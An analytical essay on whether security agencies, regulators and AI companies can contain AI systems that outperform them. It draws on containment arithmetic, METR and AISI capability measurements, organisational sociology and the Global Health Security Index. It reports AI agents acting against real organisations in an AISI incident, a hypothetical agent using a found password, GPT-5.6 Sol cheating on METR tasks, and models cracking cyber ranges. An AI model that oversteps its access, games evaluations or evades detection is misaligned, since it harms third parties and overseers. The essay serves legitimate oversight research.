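# Whether existing institutions can be relied on to contain advanced AI systems that outperform them

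## What would it mean for an institution to contain an AI system that outperforms it?

Modern states have many bodies whose job includes containing dangers, such as security agencies, regulators, courts and police forces. The companies that build advanced artificial intelligence also have safety departments. Many people expect that if an AI system became dangerous, one of these bodies would notice and stop it. They rarely argue for this expectation, and tend to raise it at the end of some other argument as the reason a bad situation would get no worse.

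Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how likely institutions are to contain a dangerous system. To take invented numbers, someone who puts the chance of a seriously dangerous system at 20%, and the chance that some institution stops it at 95%, ends up with a 1% chance of disaster. Someone who agrees on the 20% but puts the chance of stopping it at 50% ends up with 10%. So two people could agree on every technical question and still differ tenfold because one trusts institutions more.

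### Where the question comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the opposite view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares humanity before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch the nearest adult, but there are many children, each with a trigger, and Bostrom adds, "Nor is there a grown-up in sight." He did not mean this as resignation, and Chace, reviewing the book, read the passage as part of a rallying cry.

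It is still more an image than an argument. In the same year Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, remarked that Bostrom's book has a lot on why controlling such a system is hard but not much on whether humanity is likely to manage it. In MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*, he proposed studying two questions separately: what shape the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that could do the jobs people do) will take and how hard it will be, and whether civilisation will be competent enough to handle that problem when it arrives.

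A rough argument for why containment would be difficult has three parts. Nobody has a track record of controlling something smarter than they are. People usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures, and here they may get only a few tries. Rivalry also pushes everyone to hurry. The economist Thomas Schelling's example of hockey players illustrates this kind of pressure. Left to themselves, they almost never wore helmets, though nearly all of them would have voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot.

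He was pessimistic about competence. He reached this view by putting together many rough models of how the world works, as one might to guess whether self-driving taxis or a Mars colony will come first, rather than through a conceptual argument or a simple extrapolation of a trend. His favourite example was organ donation. Countries could raise donation rates by making people opt out instead of opting in, and everyone he talked to agreed that this was obviously a good idea and that it would never become standard practice. He granted that there was evidence on the other side. An observer in 1950 might well have predicted a nuclear war within fifty years, but none happened, and governments did deal with CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He thought that if AI resembles CFCs, there may be more urgent things to work on, but if it doesn't, people need to start earlier and spend more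 than they would on problems they are better at handling.

The organ-donation example seems weaker than he makes it. It shows that governments fail to copy good policies from one another, not how a security agency performs in an emergency. There is also a problem with the split itself, because organ shortages and CFCs don't adapt to what governments do about them, but an AI system might. If the system tries another route when one is blocked, the difficulty of containing it depends partly on the defence.

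### Five things that have to go right

The definitions need to account for an opponent. An institution is a lasting organisation, such as an agency, a regulator, a court or a company's safety department, with staff, rules, powers and a mandate, which is what it has a duty to do. Its capacity is what it can do. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or credentials. Containment means keeping an AI system's actions within authorised limits, and noticing, stopping and repairing any breach of them. An adversary is any opponent that adapts to the defender's measures, whether or not it intends harm. An agent that treats a firewall as an obstacle to finishing its task is therefore an adversary.

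An institution is adequate if it can do a stated task against a stated opponent in the time available. A fire brigade may be able to handle a house fire but not a burning refinery, so we can't say whether it is adequate without specifying the fire.

Suppose an AI agent working inside one company comes across a password for another company's servers and starts using it. Containing that breach requires five functions.

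1. Someone has to notice. The interval before the affected organisation learns of the breach is the time undetected, and everything else starts late by that amount. The security team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, managed this step in July 2026, when, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, it spotted unusual data transfers and found that agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations.
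2. Someone has to identify the source. An intruder with a valid password looks like an employee. Even an obvious intruder could be a criminal gang, a foreign service or an agent whose developer has no idea where it has got to.
3. Someone with the authority to do so has to decide on a response, often on incomplete evidence, and the response may mean switching off a service that customers depend on.
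4. The response has to take effect in time, before the agent has finished or moved elsewhere.
5. Someone has to repair the damage: change the passwords, restore altered files, look for back doors and copies. An institution that skips this may meet the same agent a week later, through an account it created in the meantime.

If an institution succeeds at each of the five functions 90% of the time, and the successes are independent, it succeeds at all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To succeed at all five 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each one about 98% of the time.

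The functions probably aren't independent, and assuming they are can make the estimate of overall success too high or too low. Good records help with noticing, identifying and repair, so an institution tends to succeed or fail at all three together, depending on whether it keeps them. If each function succeeds 90% of the time and all the failures occur in the same cases, the institution succeeds overall 90% of the time. But the functions can also conflict. An agency that waits until it is certain of the source will name the right culprit but act too late. If no two failures ever coincide, each of the five functions fails in a different tenth of the cases, and the institution succeeds overall only half the time. The overall success rate is therefore between 50% and 90%, however the functions depend on one another.

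The 90% figure is the less reliable part. An institution's known success rates come from opponents it has already faced, and a more capable opponent may lower the success rate of one function much more than the others. If an agent covers its tracks so well that the institution notices only 20% of its breaches, and every other function still succeeds 90% of the time, the overall success rate falls to about 13%. The institution's skill at deciding and repairing helps only with the breaches it notices.

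Two institutions can back each other up. If each independently contains a breach 59% of the time, at least one will do so about 83% of the time, or less often if both rely on the same software and have the same blind spots. But the chance of containing every breach falls as the number of breaches grows. An institution that succeeded at each function 99% of the time would contain all of ten breaches only about 60% of the time. Whether one miss in ten is tolerable depends on how much harm the miss does. Most breaches are a nuisance, but the main concern is a breach that ends in loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is difficult or impossible.

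### Better at what, and than whom?

A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at the tax office at long division, but that doesn't stop the office from doing its job. "Outperform" covers several different situations, which strain different functions of an institution. The capability gap is the amount by which an agent exceeds its overseer in skill, speed, numbers or knowledge on a particular task. The task matters because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how the company's own researchers use coding agents, reports that the agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models.

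Speed is separate from skill. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than humans at the tasks they complete. An agent no cleverer than the official dealing with it could still be beyond the institution's control before the official's committee has met. The number of agents also matters, because somebody has to watch all of them, even though each may be mediocre. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

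Bostrom and Muehlhauser had in mind a system that is better than humans at everything, which is an older idea. In a 1965 definition that appears in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI systems had not reached that level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

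Good's machine surpasses any one person, but an institution is made up of many people. They can divide the work, keep files and staff a night shift, so an agent may outperform every individual official and still not outperform the institution. An institution can also perform worse than one of its own members, for example when a junior analyst notices a problem but the memo waits days for a signature. Anyone estimating the capability gap therefore has to specify whether they are comparing the agent with individual officials or with the whole institution. Nearly all published measurements use individuals.

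### How large the gap was in 2026

METR's time horizon is the best known of these measurements. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. The agent is compared with people METR likens to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background of someone already in the job.

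METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The longest horizon it had measured by then was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That month Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

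That interval is so wide because the test suite had too few long tasks. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and since May 2026 METR has labelled values above 16 hours unreliable on that suite. In June, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made measurement harder still. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, about 71 if it excluded those runs and more than 270 if it counted them as successes, and METR considered none of the three robust. In November METR published an update that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure".

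Time horizons may overstate what AI systems can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that performance on real work is far lower. OpenAI's own figures partly support this. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is nearer to two or three hours than to twelve. But in March they had completed only 23% and 13% of these tasks. For an institution that needs several years to hire and train people, this rate of improvement is probably a better guide than the current level of performance.

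Skill at cyber attacks bears more directly on containment, since an agent that can break into a network may also be able to break out of one. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the target was easy, since the network had no active defenders or defensive software and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

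AISI then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI ran these tests without the models' usual safeguards against cyber misuse, and a mistake in the range's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

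Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that it had no security operations team and that neither people nor AI systems responded to incidents. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The range therefore left out almost everything that people do across the five functions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a staffed operations centre at least one full shift to notice something, but would have been too short for a body that needs a week to reach a decision.

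## Why do people assume that an important institution is an effective one?

AISI's results leave open how a good security team would have done against the same models. Many people would answer that question without looking at any security team. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Stopping a dangerous AI system is vital.
2. So governments must have given the task to capable people with enough resources.
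3. So those people are doing it, or will do it when the time comes.

People assume that an important institution is effective because they mistake its mandate for the capacity to carry it out. A legislature can grant a mandate in an afternoon, but capacity takes much longer to build because the agency has to hire staff, keep them from leaving for better-paid jobs, buy equipment and practise. The mandate is also far easier to see from outside. Anyone can look up which agency handles cyber attacks, but hardly anyone can find out whether its night shift would notice one.

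The move from 2 to 3 can fail as well, since some tasks are too hard even for capable people with plenty of money.

The more a task matters, the more people want results, but they also want reassurance, which is often easier to provide. So an important institution is under pressure to look effective whether or not it is.

### How an institution can look effective

The classic account is *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which the sociologists Meyer and Rowan argue that modern organisations have so much formal structure (departments, job titles, written procedures) because it earns them legitimacy. Researchers had kept finding that the daily work didn't follow this structure. People expect a proper organisation to have certain things, such as a personnel office or a safety department. An organisation that has them finds it easier to get money and to survive, whether or not they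 improve its work, while one that lacks them looks negligent. For example, a No Smoking sign protects a firm from looking negligent even if nobody enforces it.

The accepted structures are general, so they often fit an organisation's particular work poorly. A manager who checked the fit closely would mostly produce a public record of mismatches. Organisations therefore tend to "decouple" the structure from the work. They keep the official structure, let staff work in their own way, and inspect as little as possible. They also describe their goals in terms that are hard to fail at. A hospital, for example, promises to treat patients, not to cure them. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments largely accept an organisation's credentials at face value because this is more stable than inspecting it.

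Job titles help sustain people's confidence in institutions. Meyer and Rowan point out that people can say "the engineers will solve a specific problem" without knowing who the engineers are or what they will do. Similarly, people can say "the security services would step in" without knowing who would act or how.

Their paper is theoretical, with many examples but no measurements, and they leave the testing to others. They don't say whether decoupled organisations are ineffective overall. Staff who believe in the official picture may work hard behind the scenes to make it true, and a group with an untidy organisation chart may do its job well. Their argument implies only that formal structure is poor evidence of either good or bad performance.

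Whole states can have the same problem. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) examines why governments gain so little ability to police, regulate or deliver services even after they and aid donors have spent decades on reform. It attributes this partly to "isomorphic mimicry", in which a weak government copies the outward forms of a working one, which hides its inability to do the same work.

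Pritchett and colleagues think countries such as Haiti and Liberia will need many decades to reach India's administrative capability, and millennia to reach Singapore's. (That estimate assumes that progress stays slow, and Singapore's own history suggests that it needn't.) Yet donors spend billions of dollars on programmes too short to show real success, though they can still point to a government's new policy or organisation chart. Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps* explains that this appeals to donors because it is much easier to count the money spent and the reforms adopted than to find out whether anything works better.

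Pritchett and colleagues add a second mechanism, "premature load bearing", in which outsiders expect far too much of a young system and so undermine the learning and political support it needs. This seems a danger for any new agency with an urgent mandate, because people expect it to perform at once and the quickest thing it can do is make itself look like an older agency.

Sometimes nobody could do the job an institution has been given. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable*, studies plans for nuclear meltdowns, nuclear attacks and gigantic oil spills. He calls many of them "fantasy documents", because they have no chance of succeeding but serve as symbols of control and order. Clarke stresses that the planners had no experience to draw on, since nobody had ever rebuilt a society after a nuclear war. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes such planning as a way for organisations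 to reassure the groups they answer to.

One of Clarke's cases is Prince William Sound in Alaska, where oil companies had plans for cleaning up large spills. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef there and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. The companies had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours, but it took more than twelve. Arriving on time would have helped, but probably not enough, since crews at sea usually recover only a small fraction of a very large spill. The plans may still have been useful for small spills. A plan that lists the right contacts and equipment can work well up to some size of accident and be worthless beyond it, and people can't tell where that limit is just by looking at the document.

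A published plan is weak evidence that an agency can do a job when incapable agencies can write one almost as easily as capable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agencies could do a certain job, and that all of those agencies and 90% of the others have a plan. Learning that an agency has a plan then raises the chance that it could do the job from 50% to about 53%. The same caution applies to emergency plans for AI and to rankings like the pandemic preparedness index.

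### Trust in what people don't understand

People may also trust an institution because they depend on it. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, the psychologists Shepherd and Kay (2012) propose that people who find an issue too complicated feel dependent on the government to deal with it. Distrusting something they depend on is uncomfortable, so they come to trust the government more. They then avoid information about the issue because it might weaken that trust.

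In the first study, 48 undergraduates read about two obscure experimental energy technologies. Half read a plain description and half read one full of jargon. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they trusted Canada's energy agencies to manage the technologies. Average trust was 5.39 among those who read the plain version and 6.31 among those who read the jargon. If anything, one would expect the reverse, since a more complicated technology is harder to manage.

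The fifth study tested the whole chain on 58 Canadians in spring 2010, during the economic downturn. They read either a simple or a complicated account of how the economy works. Then they ticked the things they could do to get through the recession, such as growing food or walking other people's dogs. Compared with the people who had read the simple account, those who had read the complicated one:

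- ticked fewer of the 18 items (5.1 against 7.2)
- felt more dependent on the government (4.83 against 3.64, out of 9)
- trusted it more to manage the economy (4.94 against 3.66, out of 9)
- wanted more to avoid hearing about the economy (3.12 against 2.40, out of 7)

Two larger studies suggest that people avoid a subject most when avoiding it does the most harm. Shepherd and Kay told some of 163 Americans that the country had 40 years of oil left, and told the rest that it had 240. People who found resource management complicated were keener to avoid the subject, but only if they had been given the 40-year figure. In another study, of 197 Americans, a complicated account of the economy made the people worst hit by the recession less willing to read gloomy or vague headlines about it, but no less willing to read cheerful ones. It made the people least affected more willing to read gloomy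 headlines, which fits the theory less well.

These results are suggestive, but I wouldn't lean on them heavily.

A study of 48 people would detect the effect only a little more than half the time, even if the effect were real and as large as it looked. Several key results only just reached statistical significance. In the fifth study, the experimenters randomized only the description of the economy, so the links between dependence, trust and avoidance are correlations among 58 people.

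There seems to be no published direct replication, and attempts to replicate related work have gone badly. *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge* (Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues, 2024) tested an older claim that trust in the authorities affects how risky people think something is only when they feel ignorant about it. The original study used 90 students, while the new one had 1,070 people rate 33 risks. The main analysis, which was fixed in advance, found a slight reversal of the original pattern. Further analyses, not fixed in advance, suggested that trust matters more to people who feel they lack control over a risk. That is closer to Shepherd and Kay's idea of helplessness, but the effect was small.

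Shepherd and Kay also build on compensatory control theory, which holds that people who feel they lack control over their lives rely more on outside powers such as God or the government. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2019) repeated one of the theory's founding experiments with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Threatening people's sense of control did not make them believe more in a controlling God. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to replicate the founding paper, though it tested the part about God and not the part about government. Goode, Keefer and Molina found some support for the theory in *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, where Americans believed more strongly that hard work guarantees success after a threat to their sense of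 control.

The averages in the study by Pauer and colleagues do not easily fit the simple explanation that people trust whoever handles the gravest problems. Participants rated climate change the greatest of the 33 risks, at 6.02 out of 7, but had the least confidence in the authorities on it, at 2.64. They had the most confidence in the authorities on firefighting, perhaps because people can see whether a fire has gone out. AI was not on the list. The psychological explanation is therefore plausible but not well established. The organisational explanation requires us to assume less, only that people see an institution's mandate and plan but rarely see its work.

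### When importance does produce effectiveness

There are also good reasons to infer effectiveness from importance. Importance can attract money, ambitious people and scrutiny. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers. Tugs now escort loaded tankers through Prince William Sound, and the Sound hasn't had a comparable spill since. Meyer and Rowan also accept that where outsiders can easily judge what an organisation produces, they gain some power to inspect it, and efficiency often decides whether it succeeds. They contrast a car, which customers and governments can test and reject, with a high school graduate, whom they can't reject so easily.

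In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discusses when to expect competence and traces institutional failure to three causes. Sometimes decision-makers gain little by deciding well, and sometimes they can't get information that somebody else has. Some systems also have faults in several places at once, so nobody can fix them alone. This suggests, roughly, that importance should lead to effectiveness when decision-makers gain from success, they find out quickly when they are wrong, and outsiders can correct their errors.

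The price of a widely traded share meets all three. A trader who spots a mistake in the price can make money within days by trading on it, which corrects the price. Yudkowsky's contrasting example is the Bank of Japan, which he believes kept money too tight for years at an enormous cost to the country. The bank was important and full of highly qualified people, but its governors earned no more for getting policy right, and an outsider who saw the mistake had no way to profit by correcting it.

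In much of the book, Yudkowsky argues against people he calls modest, who think that anyone who disagrees with an institution full of experts should usually assume the experts are right. Their position has some merit, because almost every institution has a bad incentive somewhere, so an outsider who wants to dismiss its experts can always find a reason. Outsiders also have bad incentives of their own. The Japanese example is also less clear than he suggests. The Bank changed course in 2013 and began buying bonds on a huge scale. He takes the growth that followed as confirmation, but inflation stayed below the Bank's 2% target for most of the next nine years. So the conditions are probably more useful for deciding how far to trust an institution than for concluding that one knows better than its staff.

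Weather forecasting meets these conditions well. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts finds out every day how good its recent forecasts were. The governments that pay for it can compare its scores with those of rival centres, so its managers have strong reason to care about them. Outsiders can also correct it. In 2023, teams at Huawei and Google DeepMind used the centre's own archive of past weather to build AI models that beat its standard forecasts on many measures. In 2025, the centre began running its own AI model alongside the standard one.

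The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975, is important but poorly equipped to detect violations. The philosopher Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that its support unit had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The treaty has no inspectors, so a violation may stay hidden for years. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades, and Western governments learned its true scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. It would be unfair to call the support unit incompetent, because nobody gave it the job of detecting violations. Anyone who inferred the treaty's effectiveness from the importance of its task would have wrongly assumed that someone had that job.

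Containing AI systems looks more like the treaty than the weather in that an institution that reports no breaches may have either prevented them all or failed to notice them.

### The opposite mistake

Some people make the opposite mistake of inferring from famous failures that institutions can't do anything. They hear about the failures but not about most of the successes. If one agency faces 1,000 attacks a year and stops 99% of them, and another faces 20 and stops half, each lets ten through, so their records would look the same to someone who follows them in the newspapers.

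Lists of examples have a similar weakness. Muehlhauser's organ-donation case and Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan case are in the argument because they went badly (or seemed to), so they aren't a random sample of what governments do. They show that important institutions can fail for a long time in plain view, but not how often this happens.

Failure at one task may also be poor evidence of how an institution will do at the next, even when the same people do both in the same week. After the Exxon Valdez hit the reef, about 40 million gallons of oil were still on board, and the ship was in danger of capsizing. Exxon and the Coast Guard were failing to clean up the oil in the water, but they pumped nearly all of the remaining oil into other tankers.

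## How can an institution's adequacy be measured before it is tested in earnest?

A real emergency is the best test of an institution, but it comes too late for anyone who wants to know in advance. Until then, people have to judge from less direct evidence. Here are seven common kinds, starting with the least like the real task and the real opponent:

| Evidence | What it measures | How it can mislead |
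|---|---|---|
| Resources and legal powers | What the institution has available | It may never use them, or they may suit a different task |
| Self-assessment | What its managers believe, or want others to believe | They benefit from a good result and can't report faults they don't know about |
| Compliance audit | Whether it follows a written standard | Whoever wrote the standard may have had an older opponent in mind |
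| Exercise | How its staff handle an invented emergency | Staff usually know the date, and the organisers decide what the opponent does |
| Past record | How often it has failed, as far as anyone noticed | Past opponents may have been weak, and some failures go unnoticed |
| Covert test | Whether it stops a live opponent that staff aren't expecting | The testers may be less skilled than a real opponent and have to stop before they do damage |
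| Inquiry after a failure | What happened when a real opponent got through | It covers a single case, and mistakes look more obvious in hindsight |

A covert test is better evidence than an agency's past record, because AI agents released next year may be more capable than any the agency has faced, and the test can at least use the best agents available now. Past record is probably better evidence than any test when the threat stays the same, as it does for a fire brigade.

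Most of these kinds of evidence cover only some of the five functions of containment. A covert test is a good way to find out whether anyone notices an intruder, but a bad way to find out whether an official would switch off a service that hospitals depend on, because testers can't create that situation safely. In an exercise, the official can practise that decision, but with nothing at stake. An inquiry can follow a real breach from start to finish, including the repairs. It comes too late for the institution that failed, but institutions that work in a similar way can learn from it.

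We usually learn more about an institution when it fails a test than when it passes. If an amateur can get past the guards, a professional almost certainly can too, but guards who stop an amateur may not stop a professional. So it is worrying that undercover investigators have carried mock weapons through American airport checkpoints, and catching them would have been only mildly reassuring.

A good result is still informative if incapable institutions rarely get one. Suppose half of all agencies could do a certain job, and that 80% of those agencies would catch a covert tester, compared with 20% of the others. Learning that an agency caught one raises the chance that it could do the job from 50% to 80%. A published plan, as in the earlier example, raises it only to about 53%. But plans, budgets and laws are the easiest things to compare, especially across many countries.

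### How researchers scored 195 countries

In October 2019, the *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent and control epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The COVID-19 pandemic began a few months later, giving researchers an unusual chance to check whether such scores predict how well countries handle a real epidemic.

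The index had 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes the government's effectiveness and public confidence in it. Analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit answered the questions from public sources alone, so a country got no credit for a good plan it kept secret. They asked 195 embassies and representative offices to check the answers, and 16 responded.

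Many of the questions concerned laws, plans and resources, but Cameron and colleagues also looked for evidence of "functional, tested, proven capabilities" and found very little. Fewer than 5% of countries showed that they were required to test their emergency operations centre at least once a year, and 85% showed no evidence of having completed an exercise on a biological threat with the World Health Organization (WHO) in the past year.

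The average score in the GHS Index was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, even though its country profile, *United States*, gives it 0 for exercising its emergency plans, compared with a world average of 16.2. The same profile gives it 100 for emergency planning.

American officials had practised, despite the 0. For much of 2019 the government ran Crimson Contagion, a flu pandemic exercise in which agencies were unsure who was in charge and states had trouble requesting supplies. The public learned of the draft report only when the *New York Times* obtained it in March 2020. The report was probably better evidence of how the country would cope than anything in the index, but researchers who relied on public sources couldn't have used it. On 26 February 2020, before the report became public, President Trump held up a chart of the index's ranking at a press conference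 and pointed out that the United States was number one.

### Did the scores predict anything?

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, checked whether countries with higher scores found their first case sooner and had fewer deaths. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases from China. The median time from 31 December to the first detected case was 26 days for countries in the index's top tier, 30 for the middle tier and 27 for the bottom tier. The number of travellers a country received from the affected Chinese cities mattered much more than its score. This is a weak test of detection, because only two of the 26 countries were in the bottom tier, and a country that missed its first cases would look as if it had none.

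The index didn't predict deaths up to July 2020 either, and neither did the Joint External Evaluation, a WHO scheme in which countries volunteer for an outside assessment. The share of the population aged 65 or over was a much better predictor. For each extra percentage point, a country had about 10% more deaths per million people.

Some studies even found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had more COVID-19 deaths. Alhassan, Nketiah-Amponsah and colleagues (2022), in *Global Health Security Index not a proven surrogate for health systems capacity*, still found this almost three years into the pandemic, although the same countries had also vaccinated more of their people. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) noted in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* that most published attempts to check the index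 concluded it had failed its first real test.

These results are hard to trust because countries with good laboratories and honest records count more of their deaths, which makes them look worse. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and older people were far more likely to die of COVID-19.

*The Global Health Security Index: Another Look* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the correlation between index scores and death rates in 20 European countries reversed over time. In July 2020 it was +0.52, so countries with higher scores had more deaths. It had vanished by the end of that year, and by the end of 2021 it was −0.71. But national income per person was about as strongly correlated with excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times. In July 2021 the correlation was −0.69 for the index and −0.71 for income.

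The most thorough defence of the index comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, which depend less on whether doctors identified COVID-19 as the cause. To adjust for age, they worked out how many people in each country would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. They then divided the country's excess deaths by that number:

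ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate in each age group × number of people in that age group)

A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country would have had at American rates. Before the adjustment, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11, which could easily be chance). After it, they had fewer (a correlation of −0.39). Among countries with the same income per person, those scoring 5 points higher had a ratio 0.21 lower on average.

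This result depends heavily on who estimated the excess deaths. Many poor countries don't record most deaths, so statisticians have to model them. Ledesma and colleagues took their main estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the link with the overall score disappeared, and only a better risk environment was still associated with fewer deaths. For countries that score below 40, the Seattle estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sources rely too much on officially reported deaths. They may be right, but the estimates differ most where there is least data to check them against. Some of these researchers, including Nuzzo, had helped to create the index, though they reported the unfavourable results themselves.

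In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Higher scores again went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. They conclude that the index works better as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. Splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real link harder to detect, so the index may have some predictive power within each group, though apparently not much.

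### What survives of the index

NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, a statement from the first months of the pandemic, replies that ranking first did not mean the United States was adequately prepared. The country had ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government, and capacity is not enough if a government doesn't use it. The main finding of the 2019 report was already that no country was fully prepared, so this wasn't only hindsight. Ledesma and colleagues likewise describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans that its makers did not intend as a forecast.

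An inventory can be useful without predicting anything. A country needs laboratories to detect a new disease, even though laboratories alone won't stop it. A list of countries that lack them helps donors decide where to spend and helps governments hold each other to their treaty obligations. Donors can't buy a country better political leadership in the same way, and no treaty can require it. These are good reasons to collect the 140 separate answers, but weaker reasons to add them up and rank countries by the total.

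The United States ranked first again in the 2021 GHS Index, according to Devex's *World ‘dangerously unprepared’ for future pandemics, 2021 GHS Index finds* (2021), even though its record in the pandemic was already clear. On the age-adjusted measure used by Ledesma and colleagues, 40 of the 57 high-income countries had done better than it had.

The GHS Index can probably distinguish a country with a working government from one without, but national income does that about as well. The index is much less useful for judging which of two well-organised governments will act in time. Its scores also go out of date. The data in its 2026 report on Africa run to January 2026 and, according to the report, may not fully reflect recent cuts in foreign aid. Ratings of AI oversight that count laws, budgets and published policies probably have the same limits.

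### What does a clean record prove?

A short record without failures proves less than one might expect, even though records seem much more solid than scores because they come from real events.

Suppose an institution has faced one serious test a year for 20 years and has never failed. Suppose also that the tests were independent and that its chance of failing, p, was the same each year. The chance of 20 clean years is then (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we set this chance to 5%:

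(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If an institution has gone 20 years without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its annual failure rate is about 14%. The record is therefore strong evidence only against rates above that, and the true rate may or may not be far lower. An institution that fails in 3.4% of years has an even chance of getting through 20 years without a failure, and a 29% chance of at least one failure in the next ten. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 300 years without a failure.

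Even this calculation is generous to the institution, because it assumes that somebody seriously tested it every year and that every failure was noticed. If serious tests occurred in only five of the 20 years, the upper bound rises to 45%. If the institution notices only one failure in five, 20 apparently clean years are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 70% a year.

AI companies can collect trials much faster, since they can run an agent against their defences hundreds of times in a week. But trials that use the same agent and the same network aren't independent in the way the formula requires. They can show that this agent fails against this network, but not what would happen if either changed.

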